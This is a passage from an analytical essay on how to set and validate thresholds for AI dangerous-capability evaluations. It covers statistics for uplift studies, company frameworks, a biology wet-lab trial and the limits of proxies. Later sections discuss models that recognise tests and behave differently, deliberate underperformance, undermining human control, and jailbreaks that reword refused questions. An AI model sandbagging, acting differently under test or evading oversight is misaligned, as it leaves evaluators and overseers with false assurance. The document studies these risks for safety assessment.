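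That leaves the decision to the company's leaders, who might be satisfied too easily if they are keen to release the model. The Forum recommends some separation between the teams that assess a model and those that develop it. This helps with the testing, but not with the final decision if the same executives supervise both teams.

R1 requires a named official to approve the safeguards. If that official also runs the sales department, R1 could pass inspection every time without protecting any firm. The matrix should name someone with less to gain from the release, and that person should have to decide openly what to do about A1. NASA requires a waiver to proceed without meeting a requirement, and its *Systems Engineering Handbook* defines a waiver as a "documented authorization". A similar document for A1 would at least record who decided that the simulated firm was realistic enough, and why.

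## Setting the pass or fail line

The matrix for the running example uses the success rate in each group to decide row H1, but it doesn't include a pass or fail line. A tester therefore wouldn't know what to conclude if 22% of the participants with the model succeeded. An engineer would set the line before the study starts and would also calculate how much chance alone could change the result.

### Acceptance criteria, tolerances and margins

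An acceptance criterion defines which observable results pass and which fail. For the kettle to pass, the heating element has to be off within ten seconds of boiling in all 20 runs. A tolerance is the spread an engineer accepts around a target, such as the 119 to 121 mm allowed for the lid. A margin is the gap she leaves between her design and the limit. She allowed six seconds for the thermostat and two for the switch, which left a margin of two seconds before the ten-second limit.

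The pass line also needs a margin for measurement error. If the timer can be wrong by 0.3 seconds, a reading of 9.9 could come from a kettle that took 10.2. A cautious tester would pass only readings of 9.7 or less, which rejects every slow kettle but also some good ones. The manufacturer might prefer a line at 10.3, which passes every good kettle but also some slow ones. Both lines are consistent with the ten-second requirement, and the choice between them determines whether wrong verdicts hurt the manufacturer or the buyer.

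The running example has a more basic gap. Its statement of harm contrasts 30% with 10%, and at least three criteria would fit those figures:

| Success without and with the model | At least 30% succeed with it | Rise of at least 20 points | At least three times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | Met | Met | Met |
| 25% and 32% | Met | Not met | Not met |
| 25% and 45% | Met | Met | Not met |
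| 2% and 10% | Not met | Not met | Met |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio because it has no units, which lets people compare studies of different tasks. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. But a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, although the model adds 8 successful attackers per hundred in the first case and 40 in the second. The firm's owner presumably cares about the number of extra attacks, so the running example will use a rise of 20 percentage points.

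A tester can also fix the success rate and let task difficulty vary. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI systems, describes this method. The tester groups tasks by difficulty, plots the model's success rate at each level, and finds the difficulty at which the rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. Irregular recommends several runs of each task but doesn't argue for 10% in particular. With only ten runs at a given level, a model whose true success rate there is 10% has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing every run, which would lead the tester to underestimate its ability.

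### Showing that something is rare

Suppose the model attacks the simulated firm 30 times without a human participant and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, it fails a single run with probability 1 − *p* and all 30 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰.

| True success rate | Chance of 30 failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 9.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

A model with a true success rate of 20% would almost never fail 30 times in a row, but one with a rate of 5% would do so quite often. By convention, statisticians set the cutoff at the rate that would produce this result 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, so 30 straight failures are compatible with a model that succeeds almost one time in ten.

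To get the bound below 1%, the tester needs enough runs, *n*, that 0.99ⁿ is less than 0.05. This means *n* must exceed ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.07, so she needs 299 runs without a success. With no successes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. If the model succeeds once, she needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and resemble the attacks of interest. A model that fails 299 times against one simulated network may be failing for the same reason each time, and a network set up differently might not stop it. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

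### Butler and Finelli on extremely low failure rates

Aircraft software has to meet much lower failure limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. A single copy under test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of 3, a tester would need about 30 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the system meets the limit.

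Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two shortcuts. One is to repair each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. For a program from an earlier experiment, the trend reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take an average of 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the probability of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have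 if their errors were independent. For better programs, even long tests would not show whether errors are independent, because if two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not detect it.

AI companies that stack safeguards have the same problem. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent, but a single rewording might get past both.

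Engineers can measure very low failure rates in a few favourable cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough if a program received one input a month and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, found at least one meaningful case where engineers can quantify reliability, but thought it unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

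For everything else, Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing choices. Engineers can relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or they can stop trying to prove it by experiment and will then have to argue from the design, for instance with a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. Civil aircraft regulators also rely on the development process, and ask for stricter methods where a software fault would do more harm. Neither kind of evidence is available for a language model's abilities, because nobody designed those abilities line by line or wrote a full specification of them.

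This limits what kind of line an AI company can draw. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) considers setting a maximum probability of disaster, as aviation regulators do for each flight hour. AI developers lack the long records and well-understood failure modes that those regulators have. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but computing power is a poor indicator of danger. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, though it leaves open how to decide that a model has crossed one.

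Tests can readily check the running example because it concerns rates of 10% and 30%, but they can't practically check a claim that fewer than one attacker in a million would succeed with the model's help.

### The number of people in an uplift study

An uplift study compares two groups, and luck affects both. If the true success rates are 10% and 30%, a study with ten people in each group could easily end with two successes on each side. The tester chooses how often she is willing to be misled in each direction:

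- The significance level is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The usual figure is 5%.
- The power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. The usual figure is 80%.

Each choice corresponds to a multiplier from the bell curve: 1.96 for a two-sided 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. The average of 10% and 30% is 20%, and the standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

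*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)²

The first square root measures how much the results would vary if both groups had the same true rate, and the second measures how much they would vary if the rates were 10% and 30%. Filling in the numbers gives (1.109 + 0.460)² ÷ 0.04, or about 61.5, so the tester needs 62 people in each group.

The four-week study cost 5,000 dollars per participant in pay and attack budget, so the price of more power is easy to work out:

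| People in each group | Power to tell 10% from 30% | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 500,000 dollars |
| 62 | 80% | 620,000 dollars |
| 101 | 95% | 1,010,000 dollars |

Butler and Finelli use the traditional names for the two errors. Rejecting a good product is the producer's risk, and accepting a bad one is the consumer's risk. In the study with 62 people per group, the developer is the producer and has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. The firm's owner is the consumer and, at 80% power, has a 20% risk that the study misses a model exactly on the danger line.

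Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities and guard more against missing a dangerous model than against raising a false alarm, because a miss does more harm. They ask for at least 95% power at the 5% significance level. That seems right for harms on the scale of a pandemic. If the harm is a lost working day at a small firm, someone could reasonably decide that the extra 390,000 dollars would do more good elsewhere.

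Their proposal also depends on which effect the study is meant to detect. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth planning for. In the running example, that is a rise from 10% to 50%, which a study with 32 people per group would detect with 95% power. A study that small would often miss a tripling, which already counts as dangerous in the running example.

### Two invented results

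Suppose the tester recruits 62 people for each group, and six people in the group with only a search engine halt the network. That is 9.7%, close to the expected rate.

In one version of the study, nine people with the model succeed, or 14.5%. The rise is 4.8 points. To see how far luck could have moved it, the tester calculates its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation:

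√(0.145 × 0.855 ÷ 62 + 0.097 × 0.903 ÷ 62) = 0.058, or 5.8 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here 11.4 points, on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about −7 to +16. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of studies. The interval is compatible with no uplift, and even with a model that hinders its users, but it excludes a rise of 20 points.

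In another version, 14 of the people with the model succeed (22.6%). The rise is 12.9 points, with a standard error of 6.5 and an interval from about 0 to +26. Because that interval includes rises of both 1 point and 20 points, the study neither excludes nor establishes the danger.

The lower end of this second interval is +0.2, so the model seems to have made a statistically significant difference, though only just. But another common method, the one the sample-size formula is based on, pools the two groups to estimate chance variation and gives a *p*-value of 0.051, just short of significance at the 5% level. A developer who chose the method after seeing the data could report either result. Vaccaro and colleagues want testers to register their plans in advance, and suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register, since the plans may be sensitive.

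Vaccaro and colleagues also object to the common practice of reporting such results as "no significant difference." The phrase would accurately describe the 14 successes under the pooled method, but it would reassure most readers even though the true rise could be 26 points. They recommend an equivalence test, in which the tester sets the largest acceptable effect beforehand and has to show that the true effect is smaller. With a limit of 20 points, the model with nine successes would pass and the model with 14 would not.

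### Proving danger or proving safety

Whether the developer has to act on 14 successes depends on who has to prove what. One possible rule requires safeguards only after a study has shown a rise of at least 20 points. The opposite rule requires them until a study has shown that the rise is smaller. With six successes in the search-engine group, the two rules work out like this:

| Successes with the model | 95% interval for the rise | Safeguards only after proof of danger | Safeguards until proof of safety |
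|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 62 | −7 to +16 points | Not required | Not required |
| 14 of 62 | 0 to +26 points | Not required | Required |
| 28 of 62 | +21 to +50 points | Required | Required |

The rules give opposite results when 11 to 27 people succeed, which is the most likely range for a model near the danger line. They agree for any other number.

Requiring proof of danger makes the effective line much higher than the written one. A model with a true success rate exactly on the 30% line would trigger the safeguards only about one time in 40. Even a model that raised success to 45% would not trigger them about half the time.

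Requiring proof of safety has a drawback too. A harmless model would pass more than nine times in ten, but a model that raised success from 10% to 20%, half the dangerous increase, would pass only about a third of the time. If it failed, its developer would have to add safeguards that the danger line does not require, or pay for a larger study.

The rules also give the developer different incentives to do good research. If each group has ten people and one person succeeds without the model, seven would have to succeed with it before the whole interval was above 20 points. A developer that has to act only on proof of danger can therefore protect itself by running a tiny study. A tiny study doesn't help a developer that has to prove safety, because even one success in each group leaves an interval from −26 to +26 points. This is a strong reason to require proof of safety, especially while developers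 run most of the tests themselves.

OpenAI applied the stricter rule to Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was over the threshold for known weapons but had not established that it was. Anthropic described the new protections as a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

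A developer can also write the burden of proof into the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to find out about its surroundings. A model reaches this level when, without further safeguards, those abilities mean "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". An inconclusive test would then be enough to put a model over the line. The framework's levels for weapons and cyberattacks instead apply when a model "provides" uplift that leads to additional harm, and it is unclear from that wording how Google would treat a result like 14 against six.

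### Benchmark lines at xAI and Magic

According to METR, xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely far more on numerical benchmarks than most other developers do.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, set two conditions for deploying a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Both are requirements on the model itself, unlike the capability thresholds in most frameworks, and a tester could apply either one without asking what it meant.

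The framework does not justify either number. A model that lied in 49 tests out of 100 would have passed, and it is hard to think of a threat model that makes 49% acceptable and 51% too dangerous. The limit of 1 in 20 is more plausible, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from the critic's newsletter AI Lab Watch, points out that an earlier statement of it didn't specify whether the test includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. This matters because attackers can reword a refused question. If each rewording had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20, the company also has to ask at least 59 questions, even if the model refuses all of them.

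Neither line appears in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) refers to risk tiers and a "margin of security" without giving a figure for either, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This lets xAI allow for a flawed benchmark, which it could not do with a fixed number. But outsiders have no way to check such a judgment, whereas they could have checked the old lines against a published score.

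Magic's best-known threshold is a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. If one of its models scores higher, the company promises to add a full set of dangerous capability evaluations to its policy before it develops such models much further or releases them. The passages METR quotes do not explain the choice of 50%. The missing explanation matters less than it does for xAI, because a threshold set too low would only make Magic prepare its tests early. Setting it too high would be a more serious problem, since programming scores are only indirect evidence of skill at cyberattacks.

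Magic's policy also gives illustrative danger levels. One is a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker has to spend to find an unknown software flaw or break critical infrastructure. Another is a "substantial chance" that a talented computer science undergraduate could break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. Like the running example, the second level has an actor, a time limit and a budget, but it lacks a success rate. METR still listed the policy among the twelve published ones in December 2025.

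### Uplift figures from Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the uplift ratios from several of these cards:

| Task | Model | Ratio to the group without it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan how to acquire a biological weapon, earlier trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
| The same task, later trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No |
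| The same task, later trial | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| The same task, later trial | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Reconstruct a virus | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | Not stated |

These ratios compare scores for written work, so a ratio of 2.5 doesn't mean that 2.5 times as many people could build a weapon. The ratios are also unstable. In the first two rows, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the next. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic used groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan. A graded score gives the tester more information about each person than a success or failure does, so such a trial needs fewer people than the running example. But in groups this small, two or three unusually able participants could still change the ratio a lot.

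Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 would be hard to derive from the ratio of 2.5 alone. That is half the ratio of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example, but Anthropic added protections because it couldn't rule out the danger. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic as putting less weight on yes-or-no thresholds since February 2026 and more on an overall assessment of risk. The measure has also changed. In a virology trial, people with that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people with Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison measures the newer model's improvement over the older one, but not how much either adds to a search engine.

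In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for new types of weapon, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. No published number relates that uplift to the threshold, so a reader can't tell how close the model was to crossing it.

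### Google's alert thresholds

A test result also goes out of date, so Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold a little below a critical level, and the distance between them is the safety buffer. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. It may raise the alert threshold if the model turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable. It may adjust the threshold or test more often if progress is so fast that the buffer has become too small.

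This is a margin in the engineering sense, and it is better justified than any of the benchmark lines because the speed of progress determines how large it should be. But the policy, in force since April 2026, doesn't contain a numerical alert threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether the margin is large enough or notice when it shrinks.

The running example shows how hard it is to put a number on such a buffer. Suppose the success rate with the model could rise by eight points before the next study. The alert then has to go off at a true rate of 22% so that the model doesn't pass 30% unnoticed. Because results also vary by chance, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 22% only if no more than seven of the 62 people in the group succeed. A model that added nothing would produce about six successes on average, but about 28% of the time it would produce eight or more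 by chance and set off the alert. To keep the same buffer with fewer false alarms, the developer would have to recruit more people, or run the study more often so that the rate has less time to rise.

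## Checking that the test result says something about the harm

Suppose the tester recruits enough people, sets the 20-point threshold in advance and finds that the model stays well below it. That result is about paid volunteers and a simulated network, but the firm's owner wants to know whether a stranger with the model could halt the firm's own network. A study can follow its plan perfectly without answering that question, and validation is the process of checking whether it does.

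### How engineers validate a product

On the test bench, a technician boils clean water in the kettle and always closes the lid. To validate the design, the manufacturer might lend 30 kettles to households for a month. In these homes the water is hard, people are in a hurry, and some leave the lid open, so the kettle keeps boiling. Testing with real users in a realistic setting has exposed the false assumption that the lid will be closed. A careful engineer would have known to check this assumption, because the verification matrix listed "lid closed" as a test condition.

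In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) draw on their work in cybersecurity to give similar advice for AI tests. They start from the decision that the result will inform. In their example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. If she is worried only about employees, the model's skill at researching a target from outside hardly matters, because an employee already knows the target. Even an accurate test of that skill could be useless for her decision.

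They also show how hard it is to make a test realistic. Suppose a tester hides a known flaw in a program to find out whether a model can discover new flaws in software. The model may remember the flaw from its training data or, if the flaw is too recent for that, look it up online. The tester can cut off the internet, but the test then represents real attackers less well, because they have internet access.

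### Four assumptions behind a reassuring result

When a model fails a test of a dangerous task, its developer would like to conclude that the model can't do the task itself. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions about existing models that this conclusion depends on: that the evaluators considered every relevant path to harm, that the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. The paper treats deliberate underperformance as one way the third assumption could fail, but deliberate underperformance should have its own row because it needs a different remedy.

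| Assumption | How it could fail in the running example |
|---|---|
| The test covers the paths that matter | Attackers flood the firm's connection from outside, which the tester never considered |
| The proxy task resembles the real one | The simulated network is harder to halt than most real ones |
| The tester drew out the model's full ability | Participants don't know that the model can read a screenshot of an error message |
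| The model behaves as it would outside the test | The model recognises the simulation and gives worse advice |

For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions. Evaluators would need to know the paths to harm as well as attackers do, and they would need a version of the model without the public version's refusals. For harm that a model causes by acting on its own, the first assumption is much harder to justify, because a model may notice paths that no human has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify the other two.

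Forecasts about future models depend on seven further assumptions. One is that warning signs appear long enough before the dangerous ability for somebody to notice them and stop. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can robustly justify this assumption, because there is no method for predicting whether there will be a gap between the warning signs and the ability, or how long it will be.

They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify each one, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Taken literally, the halt requirement would probably have stopped most frontier development in 2024, since they argue that many of the assumptions had no good justification at the time. Publishing the list would be useful even without the halt. In the running example, people outside the company could see row A1 of the matrix,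 which assumes that the simulated firm is as hard to halt as a real one.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. Someone who can't read a map probably can't lead an expedition across a desert. But plenty of people who can read a map couldn't lead one either, so passing a map-reading exam proves little. Quick biology tests were reassuring in the same way while AI models were failing them.

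In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low. The passes did not support a strong argument that the risk was high, either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, contains the scores. On a set of virology questions with images, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, compared with 22% for human experts. It also beat the human scores on four sets of questions about laboratory work. On one longer virology task, the best Claude model scored 0.89, above the company's threshold of 0.8.

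The result of the planning trial was less clear. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53. This is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the margin of error in the 63% score allows ratios from 2.0 to about 3.0, which fall on both sides of the threshold. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, because it saves expensive trials for models that might qualify for weaker safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it left the uplift from Anthropic's strongest model unmeasured.

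Anthropic gave three reasons why it could not estimate real-world danger from such results. It does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a task, matters. And the company has to test proxies because it can't test the dangerous tasks themselves.

Anthropic had already applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, so its models were protected despite the ambiguity. But Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, and its case was weaker because it had to tell them it was unsure. It named the zone of ambiguity as one of three reasons for restructuring its policy that month, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the policy's higher safeguards alone.

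Some of this was foreseeable. With a threshold of 0.8 on a virology task, a developer knows at what score to stop being reassured. But it also needs to decide beforehand what it will conclude if a model reaches that score, and which slower test it will have ready by then.

Later in 2026 Anthropic became more definite about known weapons, judging that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make one. It now has some uncertainty about the higher threshold, for new types of weapon, though it judged that the model had not crossed it. MCNAIR, which reviewed that second judgment from outside, pointed out that it depends mostly on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

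### A randomised trial of novices in a laboratory

Anthropic had also looked for better evidence by supporting what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do the physical work instead of writing about it. It didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund that trial.

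The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and a firewall blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Over eight weeks, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in.

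The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks:

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with the models badly hindering novices or more than doubling their success. The trial was large enough to detect the difference Hong and colleagues had planned for, with success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished in either group, it had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

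The result is more informative in percentage points. The interval for the difference between the groups is roughly −10 to +7 points, so the trial would rule out the 20-point rise that the running example treats as dangerous. The interval still allows seven extra successes per hundred attempts, which might be tolerable if the harm is a lost working day but not if it is a pandemic.

The group with the models did get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

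Experts had expected a much larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without the models and 27% with them. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and those of people with a record of accurate forecasting were the closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to worry about validating a threat model by asking specialists whether it sounds right.

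Comparing the laboratory result with computer-based work also shows the gap between knowledge and practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a study in which novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours on the longest, and access to AI models helped them substantially. A developer who treated such problems as a proxy for laboratory work in 2025 would have overestimated the danger from novices, at least.

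### From the laboratory to the world

The trial used a real laboratory and real novices, which makes it far more representative than a quiz. But some of its conditions made success easier than it would be in real life. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. Other conditions made success harder, since participants had only eight weeks and could not ask another person for help. METR (2026), in an article by one of the trial's senior researchers, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

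Parry and colleagues tried to quantify the link between the trial and the harm. They asked their forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with the models and 5% without. The forecasters therefore thought that a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the real-world risk. These are opinions, and the virologists' record on the trial itself is a reason for caution. But a developer could use the same method to state how much it thinks its own proxy matters, and others could then dispute the figure.

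### Why the result aged before publication

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. METR counts four new frontier models released during that time. The organisers gave participants two of them, GPT-5 when about two weeks remained and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. An engineer who changed the kettle's thermostat halfway through the 20 test runs would normally have to start again. Restarting this trial would have made the problem worse, because even newer models would have come out before it ended. The paper was published on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by then.

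How much this matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked practical skill, a model that writes better text might not help them much, and the result could hold for years. If the models gave them bad advice, the result would no longer hold once the advice improved.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the answer in the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with the models seemed to have got this step right, but only 12 finished the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore perhaps as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21%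 (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is strong evidence that the trial's result does not describe current models. However, the reanalysis does not establish how much current models would help, because it included no laboratory work with a 2026 model.

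The obvious remedy is to repeat the trial, and METR suggests doing so about every six months, with benchmarks in between. The first trial cost 1.9 million dollars and occupied four people for more than a year. According to the article, later trials should be quicker, and skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money. But if each trial took as long to run and publish as the first, results for a model that just missed one would be published about 14 months later, after a six-month wait for the next trial and nearly eight more months until the paper.

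Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gap with a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, fitted to the results of earlier trials. This costs little, but each new model tends to score higher than any model in the data, and a formula is least reliable outside the range it was fitted to. They also propose testing proxies on other safe tasks first. A proxy would qualify if it explained, for instance, more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That leaves up to 75% unexplained, which seems too much for a safety argument, and it still has to be assumed that a proxy that works on safe tasks also works on the dangerous one.

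### Unused ability and missing paths

The trial also illustrates how hard elicitation is when someone other than the tester uses the model. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the people given the models never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images. It isn't clear that this held anyone back, since people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check. Still, the trial measured how well novices could use the models in 2025, and that will change as people get more practice.

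Elicitation can also fail when the model works alone. In February 2026 Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could plan misbehaviour so rare that testing would miss it. The company judged that it had clearly failed to draw out the model's ability and had no confidence in the value of the results. Publishing this was good practice, because the score alone might have reassured readers.

The third weakness is that the laboratory trial covered only novices. METR expects studies of expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for novel research. Whom developers study can affect whom they defend against. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic said it aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because it believed those models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user. If that belief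 was wrong, both the tests and the safeguards gave too little attention to sophisticated users.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) disputed that belief in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and called for benchmarks that cover the key elements of success more fully. The laboratory trial weakens any version of their claim that extends to ordinary novices using the models of 2025. It does not refute their claim about motivated users, because its participants were students paid by the hour.

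### Models that recognise tests

A kettle boils water the same way whether or not an engineer is timing it, but an AI model can read the test and may notice signs that the setting is fake, such as a company network with no old emails or employees who all joined on the same day. Anthropic called this the biggest challenge in its assessments of whether Opus 4.6 might pursue harmful aims. If a model can reliably tell a test from real use and acts differently in each, the test results do not predict what it will do after release.

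The company tried to make its tests more representative by copying the instructions and tools its staff use with the model, basing some scenarios on real work, and filtering out unrealistic messages. It also studied records of actual use inside the company, where there was no test for the model to recognise. Researchers tried to suppress the patterns inside the model that might lead it to believe it was being tested, and ran most of the important evaluations with and without this suppression. Similar behaviour in both cases is reassuring only to the extent that the suppression works.

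Anthropic concluded that the risk was under control for Opus 4.6 but would grow as models improved, and it admitted that many of its tests were recognisably unrealistic. It also argued that the problem is worse in some areas than in others. A model that intends to sabotage its developer has more reason to hide that intention than a model that is good at virology has to hide its knowledge. This makes the assumption easier to defend for the running example, where the danger comes from the human user. The four-week study also helps because the model would be answering real questions from confused people, which look much like ordinary use.

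### Attackers who adapt

A more general objection to borrowing from engineering is that attackers adapt. Engineers can estimate the heaviest load on a bridge, add a margin and expect the calculation to hold for decades, because traffic doesn't change in response to the bridge's weak points. An attacker who finds one path blocked will try another, so we may learn little about the next attack from testing the first path.

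Security engineers have always had this problem. They usually state what they assume the attacker has, claim protection only against that attacker, and test again when the assumption changes. Safe makers, for example, rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands a person with specified tools. The running example's limits of 1,000 dollars and four weeks serve the same purpose. An attacker who succeeds with 100,000 dollars does not contradict the result, because the claim covers only attackers within those limits.

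Anthropic uses this approach for known biological weapons. It assumes that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work across the whole subject without making the model's answers worse. If that assumption were wrong and an attacker could get a usable plan in one session, Anthropic says its safeguards would still help, but it would be less confident in them. The report lists changes that would prompt a reassessment, such as attackers needing a shorter period of access.

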